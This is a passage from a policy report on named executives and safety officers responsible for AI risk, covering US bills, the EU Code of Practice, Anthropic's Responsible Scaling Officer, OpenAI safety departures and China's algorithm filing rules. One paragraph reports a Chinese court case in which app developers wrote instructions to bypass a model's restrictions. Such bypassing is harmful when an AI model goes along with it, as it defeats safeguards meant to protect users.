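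American food and drug law already has a stricter rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, after inspectors found rats in a company warehouse in Baltimore. Park had not caused the problem and had delegated sanitation to others. But he had the authority to prevent or correct it, and the government had warned him about rodents at another warehouse. Park was fined $250, but under the same doctrine two executives of an Iowa egg producer each received three months in prison over a salmonella outbreak in 2010.

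A similar rule for AI would fill two gaps in the current bills. Prosecutors would not need to prove what an executive knew, and they could charge someone for failing to prevent a violation as well as for ordering it. The rule would not require companies to name a responsible person in advance, because Park was liable through his position. But naming someone would settle who had the authority, which is harder to determine in a company where research, security and product teams all influence a release.

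### The case against

The most damaging objection to personal liability in SB 1047 was that developers would go to prison for what other people did with their models. That described the bill's perjury clause poorly, but it would be a stronger criticism of a rule like the one in *Park*. A warehouse owner knows how to keep rats out, whereas an AI executive may follow the best available methods and still release a model with a dangerous ability that nobody found. *Park* allows a defence for someone who was powerless to prevent the violation, though few executives would want to rely on it.

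Three of the nine justices dissented in *Park*, objecting that the jury could convict without finding that Park had been even negligent. Legal critics of the doctrine have made the same complaint ever since, because criminal punishment normally requires some personal fault. A due diligence defence would meet much of this objection, as would a civil duty to take reasonable steps, like the one British bankers have.

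Requiring proof of knowledge creates the opposite problem, because it rewards executives who avoid finding out. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he had been unaware that the company's chips were being diverted to China through a customer. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness", as Hashim and colleagues reported. If a law punished only knowing misconduct, regulators would be left arguing about what an executive knew. SB 1047 handled this better by requiring a description of the signing officer's checks, which would have shown whether the executive had tried to find out.

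Executives may also not pay financial penalties themselves. American companies commonly promise to cover their executives' legal costs, and state law often lets companies pay the fines as well if the executive acted in good faith. Investors and customers would then bear much of the cost. Prison sentences and bans from a role are harder to shift to others, which is a reason to use them, but companies would also have more reason to fight a bill that included them.

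Finally, personal liability competes with other demands for legislators' attention, and safety groups have not treated it as essential. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders. Their minimum demands were binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. They also called whistleblower protections important, but did not mention personal liability. Their priorities are reasonable, because an executive can answer for compliance only if there is a clear standard to comply with. But a bill that sets such a standard could add a named executive in a few lines of text, so legislators would not have to choose between the two.

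### Where the main texts stand

| Text | Person named | Personal sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Senior personnel; chief technology officer or someone more senior signs yearly statement | Perjury in early versions; no criminal penalty after August 2024 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | None | None; fines on the developer | In force since January 2026 |
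| RAISE Act, New York, first version | Senior compliance personnel | None; fines on the developer | Replaced in March 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, amended | Points of contact | None; fines on the developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois law | Not among the main features listed by AEI | Not among the main features listed by AEI | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Three points of contact; outside auditors and evaluators sign | Up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilfully breaking an emergency order | Not passed; Trahan has revised it |
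| SAFE AI Act | None mentioned in the sponsors' announcement | Civil penalties promised, without mention of individuals | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | None mentioned by Hashim and colleagues | Introduced on 3 December 2026 |
| White House Accord | None; safety teams, auditors and boards | None | Voluntary; teams and auditors due by 31 December |

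## The EU code of practice and the safety officers AI companies appoint

The European Union requires foreign AI developers to name a representative in Europe, and companies that sign its voluntary code of practice commit to making particular executives responsible for the most serious risks. Individuals face no punishment under either measure. Anthropic has voluntarily gone further by creating a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who approves its risk assessments jointly with the chief executive. Anthropic has delayed models for safety reasons, but it is unclear whether the RSO was involved in those decisions, and the company can redefine or abolish the post.

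### The authorised representative

The EU AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before putting such a model on the EU market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces this rule. The representative can be a person or an organisation, so an American developer could appoint an EU subsidiary or law firm.

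The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documents and met its other duties, and keeps copies for the authorities for ten years, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can contact the representative in addition to or instead of the provider.

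Most of the representative's duties are paperwork, much like the contact role of Canada's licence holder representative. Unusually, though, Article 54 also requires a representative with reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act to end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. A US laboratory does not have to tell its regulator why its Responsible Official has resigned.

How well the duty works depends on what the representative knows. A law firm that sees the documents is unlikely to learn about a test the developer chose not to run, and it would lose a client by speaking up.

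### Who answers for risk under the Code

The Act mostly divides duties between companies, which *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) sorts into foundation model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also covers how a company divides the work internally. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Commitment 8 of the chapter splits responsibility for systemic risks into four parts.

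| Responsibility | What it involves | Who the Code suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the company's risk processes | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Help with the risk processes and check them | At least one executive who does not run research or products |
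| Assurance | Tell the board whether the processes are adequate | The head of internal audit or a similar person |

The Code presumes that a company with these arrangements has met the measure, though a company may choose others that suit its structure.

The most valuable part of the Code's suggestion is that it separates ownership from monitoring. Merial did not separate them at Pirbright, where its site director was also the lead safety officer. A developer that followed the suggestion would have a senior executive whose job did not depend on shipping the next model.

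CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code also expects companies to give the people in charge appropriate resources, let staff challenge decisions about systemic risk, and not retaliate against employees who report concerns to the authorities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), with a section on these responsibilities that developers could adapt.

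Commitment 8 is still much weaker than the rules for British bankers. No regulator approves the executives, and they don't sign personal statements of duties. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the Code with company policies, cites another measure that requires signatories to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable before they develop or release it. The company makes that decision, and the monitoring executive cannot veto it.

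Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that ignores Commitment 8 loses a convenient way to show that it meets the Act's binding duties, but ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

Those duties took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

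The Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's $1 million per violation. A fine that large gives a board a good reason to listen to its monitoring executive, even though the executive risks nothing personally.

### What Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer can do

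Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, makes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for implementing the policy. The RSO approves relevant decisions about developing and deploying models, reviews major contracts, and oversees implementation, including whether it has enough resources. The RSO also receives reports of noncompliance, proposes changes to the policy, and makes judgement calls about how to interpret it.

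On paper, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a stronger role than most of the officers in laboratories. Anthropic's policy expressly gives the RSO the power to approve decisions, while the US and Canadian rules don't expressly give their officers the power to stop an experiment.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, became its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) around the time of the October 2024 policy update, according to AI Productivity. The 2026 policy does not name the RSO. A co-founder has the standing to argue with a chief executive, which a biosafety manager usually lacks. But a chief science officer also helps to lead the research that the RSO is supposed to restrain. Such a person fits the Code's description of a risk owner, so the company would need somebody else to do the monitoring.

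The RSO's main formal task is to approve Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. These assess the dangers of its models and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Internal experts draft each report, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the RSO then make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board, learn of the decision afterwards.

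The board and the trust must approve a report themselves only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger because competitors' models are just as risky. This exception is sensible, since executives under commercial pressure would find that argument especially tempting.

Suppose the RSO wants another month of tests on a new model and the chief executive wants to release it on Monday. The policy seems to require both to agree, so the RSO's refusal should block the release. But the policy has no procedure for a deadlock, and it does not specify whom the RSO reports to or who appoints or can remove the RSO. It commits Anthropic to maintaining the position but not to keeping the same person in it. The veto is much weaker if the chief executive can replace the RSO before Monday.

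Anthropic's staff can report noncompliance, openly or anonymously, to either the RSO or at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the reporter from retaliation and update the board every quarter, including on complaints it could not substantiate. It must promptly notify the board of any proven breach that involves a material safety risk. If a chief executive ignored a refusal, the RSO could presumably use the same process to at least bring the dispute to the board.

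### How the role has changed

The RSO role dates from the first version of the policy in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed then to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. An RSO who wanted to stop a model could cite that commitment.

Version 3.0 dropped it in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It still promises to delay in a few situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In other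 situations, the RSO has to persuade the chief executive that a delay is justified.

Supervision of the RSO has increased, though the RSO no longer has a firm rule to cite. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, staff could anonymously notify the RSO of possible breaches, and the newer version adds alternative recipients for these reports. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

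The RSO also helps write the rules that the RSO interprets. Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several small lapses, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late. It then extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic had a reasonable justification, since rushed tests are often poor, but a pathogen laboratory that missed an annual inspection could not respond by changing the requirement to one every two years.

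Whether AI has met the threshold for automated AI research depends heavily on interpretation. Anthropic considers it met if, for example, AI doubles the pace of AI progress. The company revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted that it had been difficult to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

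Five days later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). American law lets investors sue the people who sign a company's registration statement if it contains a materially false claim, although signatories other than the company can defend themselves by proving that they investigated properly. Some Anthropic executives and directors have therefore signed a judgement about AI risk for which they could be personally liable. However, that liability is to investors, and the RSO need not be among the signatories.

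### Evidence that an officer changed a release

Anthropic's policy affected at least one launch. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, known as ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or similar weapons. The policy in force gave the final decision to the chief executive and the RSO, so Kaplan presumably approved the stricter protections, but it is unclear whether he had to argue for them.

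In the clearest case of delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed in November 2026 that the company had postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the files that contain it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on more capable ones.

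Lotz attributes the announcement to Amodei and does not mention the RSO. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents Anthropic's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles that he wants Congress to make law. An RSO could have proposed any of these steps, and an RSO who persuades colleagues early never has to refuse anything in public. But the record would be the same if the chief executive had made every decision and the RSO had agreed. Anthropic could settle the question by recording in each Risk Report what the RSO asked to change.

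For eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An officer who oversees safeguards should notice such a lapse sooner. Still, Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 Risk Report, which its RSO had to approve, and few of the laboratories described earlier volunteered as much. The report also described an internal model that the company had no plans to release, but a company can shelve a model for many reasons besides safety.

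### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Other developers rely more on groups. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The board can reverse that decision, but nobody else can block a release that the chief executive wants.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 leaves such decisions to the company's governance bodies. Committees can pool expertise, but they also let members excuse themselves, as bankers did, by saying that the decision was collective. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI said it intended to appoint a "risk owner" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. This is closer to a named responsible person, but the stated intention commits xAI to very little.

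In 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under Mia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety. She reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint. In the memo announcing the change, Chen acknowledged that the company was training models much faster and its release cycles had become much shorter.

A good argument for the merger is that safety staff who work alongside researchers hear about problems earlier, and The Next Web quotes a promise of a more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. But the most senior safety executive now answers to the person responsible for producing new models. To match the arrangement the Code suggests, OpenAI would need another executive, outside research, to do the monitoring.

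### Safety leaders who left

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had come second to products. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Leike said the team had struggled to get enough. OpenAI dissolved the team after he and his co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left.

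Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. In February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Gizmodo mocked the turnover among OpenAI's safety leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Achiam, head of safety systems Johannes Heidecke and head of ethics Chloé Bakalar had all left by August, Bakalar after less than a year at the company.

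By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned as well and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026 and warned that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026).

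People leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, including high pay at rivals, so the departures do not prove that managers overruled anyone. Leike's and Robinson's criticisms are better evidence, but they concern priorities and culture and do not identify a release that either man tried to stop. The disbanded teams are more telling because they show how easily a company can remove a safety post when no law requires it.

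### A post the employer created

The five questions show the same weakness in all these corporate roles. The company chooses the person, who isn't vetted the way the government vets a Responsible Official. Anthropic's RSO has the power of approval, while safety leaders at other companies mostly advise. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who disclose catastrophic risks, but nothing in Anthropic's policy protects an RSO who simply keeps refusing approval. No one in these roles faces a personal sanction for doing the job badly.

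SB 53's fines for breaking a published framework may not apply if Anthropic disregards the RSO's powers. The Responsible Scaling Policy sets out those powers, but Anthropic describes that policy as voluntary and deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The state can enforce the powers most easily if those documents repeat them.

Anthropic's own procedure for changing its policy gives the RSO's post some protection. The chief executive and the RSO propose changes together, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Read literally, this means the RSO would have to join in any proposal to abolish the post. But a chief executive who could choose a new RSO could appoint someone willing to do so.

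## China's named algorithm safety officers and fines on individuals

China already makes many AI providers name a person responsible for algorithm safety, and its data laws let regulators fine executives personally. The algorithm rules set no penalty for the named person, but regulators can use the data laws to fine executives who don't hold that role. In the best-known case, the regulator fined the two most senior executives of the ride-hailing company Didi in 2022.

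### Who has to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has run a filing system for algorithms since March 2022. The original rules, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), cover services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities". Their providers must file within 10 working days of launch. Later rules extended the system to AI-generated media and, in August 2023, to generative AI services such as chatbots.

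Xie and Zhao (2023), in *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements for Generative AI Services*, advise companies to read the wording broadly. In their experience, a service may count if it is open to the general public or lets users comment or post. A company that builds a product on another company's model may have to file, and so may the supplier.

The duty applies to AI services offered to the public, regardless of how dangerous the underlying model is. The 2023 rules exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer could therefore train a model that helps people make biological weapons and use it internally without ever having to file it. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing to close this gap.

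Chatbots and similar products usually face a second, much harder filing. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a 2024 account by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, describes the original algorithm filing as largely a formality. For the second, the authorities test the model before its release and can send it back for more training several times. The *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large Model Filing and Registration*, from Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau, lists what the company must supply, including blocked keywords, test questions, and test accounts with and without the extra content filters.

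Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. The testing suggests that it does in practice, because the regulator can keep a model off the market until satisfied with it.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, counts more than 6,000 algorithm filings in China, plus 796 generative AI services filed nationally and 481 registered locally. Many companies have filed more than once, so there are fewer named officers than filings, but probably far more than the roughly 230 Responsible Officials in the US.

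### The name on the form

Before filing an algorithm, a company must identify its legal representative, a person responsible for algorithm safety and a contact for the filing, according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AI Algorithm Filing?*. The legal representative, an individual whose acts bind the company, is a general feature of Chinese company law, while the algorithm safety officer is specific to this system. Translations of the officer's title vary because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". According to BestHub's *Understanding China’s Algorithm Filing Requirements*, the officer must also supply a commitment.

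The requirement to name an algorithm safety officer seems to come from the filing form. The 2022 rules do not mention the officer. They require a provider to have "specialized personnel" suited to the size of its service and list what it must file, including its own name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. An earlier policy document, DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), told companies to set up a system of responsibility for algorithm safety but did not say that one person should lead it.

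A company can name an officer on a form without giving that person any power. The 2022 rules do not require the officer to have any particular qualifications or seniority, and they do not give the officer a right to stop a launch or protection from dismissal. A company that named a junior lawyer would not clearly be breaking the rules. China's rules for pathogens are firmer. Its Biosecurity Law makes the head of a laboratory, and the legal representative of the institution that set it up, responsible for the laboratory's biosafety.

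Zhong Lun Law Firm's *Deciphering The AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part I)* (2023) explains that the company must give details of a dedicated algorithm security department and of its policies on monitoring, emergencies, ethics review and penalties for violations. CAC staff check this information before the company can file its algorithm, so they could reject a department that plainly exists only on paper. But the rules do not provide for a test of the individual officer like the one British regulators apply to senior bankers.

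The CAC does not publish the officer's name. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that the first published entries were usually a single page of short answers about how the algorithm worked. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media site, was so general that an outsider could have guessed it. The CAC keeps the rest of the filing private, and the company has 10 working days to update it when the information changes. The CAC can therefore contact the officer after an incident, but journalists and customers can't learn from the registry who is responsible for a chatbot.

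A provider that fails to file, or files false information, can be fined between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (up to about $14,000) in serious cases. Losing access to customers is a bigger threat. In 2023 Apple removed nearly 100 AI apps from its Chinese store. Wang and Yang report in *AI Compliance in Practice (Part 1)* that Huawei, Xiaomi and other app stores accept generative AI apps only after the provider has filed.

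### Named people in the data laws

Three broader laws also require named people, and an AI company may fall under all of them.

| Person responsible for | Who must name one | What the rules add |
|---|---|---|
| Network security | Every network operator | Background check at operators of critical infrastructure |
| Data security | Organisations that handle "important data", a category linked to national security and the public interest | Expertise, management experience, a place in senior management and the right to report directly to regulators |
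| Personal information protection | Organisations that handle the data of at least a million people | Supervises how the organisation uses the data; the regulator receives the person's name and contact details |

The data security officer has the best-designed role. Since January 2025, China's Network Data Security Management Regulations have required this officer to be a member of management and allowed them to report directly to the authorities. American and Canadian laboratory rules do not require seniority as clearly. However, the Chinese regulations do not expressly protect the officer from dismissal, so an officer who reports a problem could still lose their job.

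These laws impose fines on the organisation and on the managers and staff "directly responsible" for the violation. Whether someone is directly responsible depends on their part in the violation, not on whether the company filed their name. A chief executive who made the decision could therefore be fined, while a named officer who was kept out of it might not be.

| Rules | Maximum for the organisation | Maximum for an individual |
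|---|---|---|
| 2022 algorithm rules | 100,000 yuan | None specified |
| Data Security Law, failure to protect data with serious consequences | 2 million yuan | 200,000 yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | 10 million yuan | 1 million yuan |
| Personal Information Protection Law, serious violations | 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover | 1 million yuan and a temporary ban from senior posts |

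The Cybersecurity Law figures come from amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. The highest fines are for network security failures with especially grave results, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The amendments raised the maximum fine for a manager who fails in these duties tenfold, from 100,000 yuan to 1 million yuan. They also added an article on AI, which provides for state support for research, ethics rules and risk monitoring but does not require developers to name anyone.

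An individual facing one of these fines has something like a due diligence defence. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, the authorities generally may not punish someone who can prove that they were not at fault.

The 2023 rules on generative AI refer regulators to these laws for penalties, so the personal fines can apply to AI executives. A regulator could use the data laws to fine managers at a chatbot company that leaked its users' conversations. It would have more trouble finding a provision to use if the company released a model with a dangerous biological capability but kept its network and data secure.

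### Didi

Didi listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of Didi and soon ordered app stores to remove its app. The company left the New York exchange in June 2022.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, for violations that it said had begun in 2015. It accused the company of illegally handling nearly 65 billion pieces of personal information, including facial recognition data and screenshots taken from passengers' phones. The fine was about 4.6% of Didi's 2021 revenue, close to the legal maximum of 5%.

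The CAC also fined Cheng Wei, the chairman and chief executive, and Jean Liu, the president, 1 million yuan each, the most the Personal Information Protection Law allowed for an individual. Didi's fine was about 8,000 times as large as either executive's, whereas TSB's was about 600 times as large as Carlos Abarca's. At the British ratio, Cheng and Liu would each have paid about 13 million yuan.

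Didi's shares lost more than 80% of their value between the listing and the delisting. Cheng owned roughly 7% of the company, which suggests a paper loss of around $4 billion, compared with his fine of less than $150,000. The investigation did not cause all of the fall, but an executive in his position would worry more about provoking the regulator than about paying the fine.

The CAC's reasoning is more useful to AI policy than the size of the fines. Didi's committees for information security and personal information protection helped direct its various businesses. The CAC treated the violations as the result of the company's central decisions and held that Cheng and Liu bore supervisory responsibility for them, despite the committees.

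However, the announcement did not explain what either executive had known or ordered. Another manager could learn from it that holding a senior post can lead to a fine, but not which precautions would have prevented one. The CAC did not announce a ban for either executive. Cheng stayed in charge, and Liu remained president until 2024.

Didi is an extreme case because of its size. In August 2023 police in Nanchang fined a university 800,000 yuan under the Data Security Law, and the person mainly responsible 50,000 yuan, after the personal details of more than 30,000 staff and students appeared for sale online. The university paid 16 times as much as the individual, whose fine may well have equalled several months' salary. A fine of up to 1 million yuan can deter a university administrator or the head of a small company, but it is a trivial sum to a billionaire.

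### Personal penalties in AI cases

The harshest personal punishment in a Chinese AI case came from ordinary criminal law. In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind Alien Chat, an AI companion app, for producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other eighteen months. The court found that they wrote instructions to bypass the underlying model's restrictions. They appealed, and a higher court heard the appeal in January 2026.

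The court judged the two on what they had done with the app, not on any role listed for them in a filing. The case shows that Chinese courts will hold developers personally responsible for a model's output, at least when that output is pornography. It is much weaker evidence of how the courts would treat an executive who skipped a test for dangerous capabilities.

Filing violations have led to milder measures. In July 2024, Chongqing authorities summoned operators of websites offering generative AI without a safety assessment or filing, and ordered them to stop the services immediately. Such an order is still a quick and effective remedy. Wang and Yang note that officials published few details.

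### Control of content and the limits of the evidence

The officer's job includes a lot of censorship. The 2022 rules require providers to promote "mainstream value orientations", and the 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022) reported that the regulator was concentrating on companies able to influence public opinion. The insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that content would also be the priority in tests of generative models, although no official account of those tests exists.

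A company could therefore have a busy and well-funded algorithm safety officer who spends most of the day on banned keywords and never looks at cyberattacks or loss of control. The regulator could use the same system for other risks, since it already gets access to models before release and a description of each company's safety department. Sheehan and Du compare the system to China's early attempts to control social media, which looked clumsy but gave officials enough understanding to tighten the rules later. They also doubt the CAC's technical expertise. In one reported meeting, employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had to use metaphors to explain their algorithms.

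Outsiders can't easily tell whether the naming requirement has made anything safer. The CAC publishes successful filings but not failed ones, and companies that fall short usually revise their model and try again. If an officer delayed a launch for good reasons, there would be no public record of it.

Chinese legal scholars have mostly studied the legal design of the filing system rather than the officer's effect. Liu (2025), in *Difficulties and Improvements in the Filing Duty of Algorithm Recommendation Service Providers*, argues that the legal nature of filing is disputed, its scope unclear and its disclosure arrangements inadequate. *The Present State and Future Path of Generative AI Algorithm Filing* criticises the authorities for not fully carrying out their own duties in the process. Measuring the officer's effect would require something like a comparison of incidents at companies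 before and after they appointed one, and the published filings don't contain the data for this.

### Plans for a wider AI law

China may soon have a chance to strengthen the role through a general AI law. The law was on the national legislature's agenda in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Governance in China* (2026), but no draft was public.

Developers of public-facing systems already have to disclose their risk management arrangements to the CAC, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. To strengthen the officer's role, legislators could copy the rule for important data, which requires the officer to be a senior manager who can report directly to the regulator. They would also have to extend the duty to models that a company does not release to the public, and decide whether a fine of 1 million yuan is enough to deter the people who run the largest AI companies.

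## What separates a meaningful duty from a symbolic one

A duty on a named person is meaningful if it gives that person a reason and the means to change what the organisation does. Most existing arrangements do only part of this. The table applies the five questions to rules and policies already adopted, and leaves out bills because they have no record of use.

| Regime | Who chooses and approves? | Power to order or stop | Protection from employer | Personal sanction | Has anyone used it? |
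|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratories: Responsible Official | Employer chooses; government approves | Acts for the organisation; no express power to halt an experiment | None in the rules; anonymous hotlines | Fine of up to $435,272 per violation | Not in the 23 published settlements |
| Canadian laboratories: BSO and representative | Employer chooses; BSO must meet set qualifications | BSO can demand records; representative may use licence holder's powers | Nobody may obstruct the BSO | Fine or prison | No published figures |
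| British animal pathogen licences: competent person | Licence holder chooses | Advises only | Right to enough time and resources, but not to keep the job | None attached to the role | Prosecutors charged organisations |
| British banks: senior managers | Bank chooses; regulators approve | Run their part of the business | Regulators vet any successor | Fine, reprimand or ban | Rarely; TSB's information chief paid £81,620 |
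| Sarbanes-Oxley: chief executive and finance chief | Company chooses; law specifies the posts | Run the company and its finances | Law protects employees who report fraud | Up to 20 years in prison and $5 million | One guilty plea at HealthSouth; its founder was acquitted |
| California's SB 53 | Developer decides whether to name anyone | Whatever its own framework grants | Ban on retaliation against safety staff who disclose catastrophic risks | None | No sanction to use |
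| New York's amended RAISE Act: points of contact | Developer chooses | None specified | No specific protection | None | No sanction to use |
| EU authorised representative | Provider chooses | Checks documents; must quit and tell the AI Office if the provider breaks the Act | Can be an outside firm | None | No sanction to use |
| EU Code of Practice: risk executives | Company chooses | Manage or monitor risks; no veto | Code tells companies not to retaliate against staff who report concerns | None | No sanction to use |
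| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Company chooses | Approves risk assessments jointly with the chief executive | None against dismissal | None | No sanction to use |
| China: algorithm safety officer | Company chooses; regulator receives the name | None specified | None specified | None for the role; data laws allow fines of up to 1 million yuan on those directly responsible | Two Didi executives paid the maximum |

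In every case the organisation chooses the person, and none of these arrangements expressly combines a power to stop work with protection from dismissal. The main difference is that the job mostly goes to specialists who know the work under laboratory rules, and to executives who already control money and staff under bank and accounting rules. Executives of that kind received the best-known personal fines, at TSB and Didi.

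*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter test for AI companies. A company would have to publish the name of the person who owns a decision, the date the arrangement began, and a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. It would also have to show that someone has used or tested the power to stop, or admit that nobody has. Even Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer fails this test, because the company's policy does not name the officer and no public record shows a refusal. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping such records, but the test takes little effort to apply.

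### When punishing a person adds something

A company that has to pay for the harm it causes already has a reason to discipline careless staff. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, argue that the government has a reason to punish them too, because it can impose harsher punishments than an employer can.

In their numerical example, an employee's carelessness raises the chance of a $500,000 accident from 1% to 4%. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and prevents an average of $15,000 in harm, so it is worthwhile. But if the employer can at most withhold the year's wage of about $32,300 after an accident, the three-point increase in risk costs the employee only about $970 on average. That is less than the $2,000 cost of taking care, so a self-interested employee would be careless.

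If the state adds a $100,000 fine, the employer has to raise the wage to about $33,300 to make up for the danger, so an accident would cost the employee about $133,300. Three per cent of that is $4,000, twice the cost of taking care, so the employee becomes careful. The employer also gains, because its expected bill for wages and accidents falls from $50,000 to $38,000, even if it still pays for all the harm.

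Polinsky and Shavell would make the company pay for accidents whether or not anyone was careless, but punish employees only if they fell below a set standard of care. Employees then have a strong reason to meet the standard, because doing so spares them all punishment. The threat of prison can deter carelessness without the government imprisoning careful people. This favours a duty to take reasonable steps, like the one on British bankers, over automatically punishing whoever holds the post.

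### Three conditions, applied to a frontier developer

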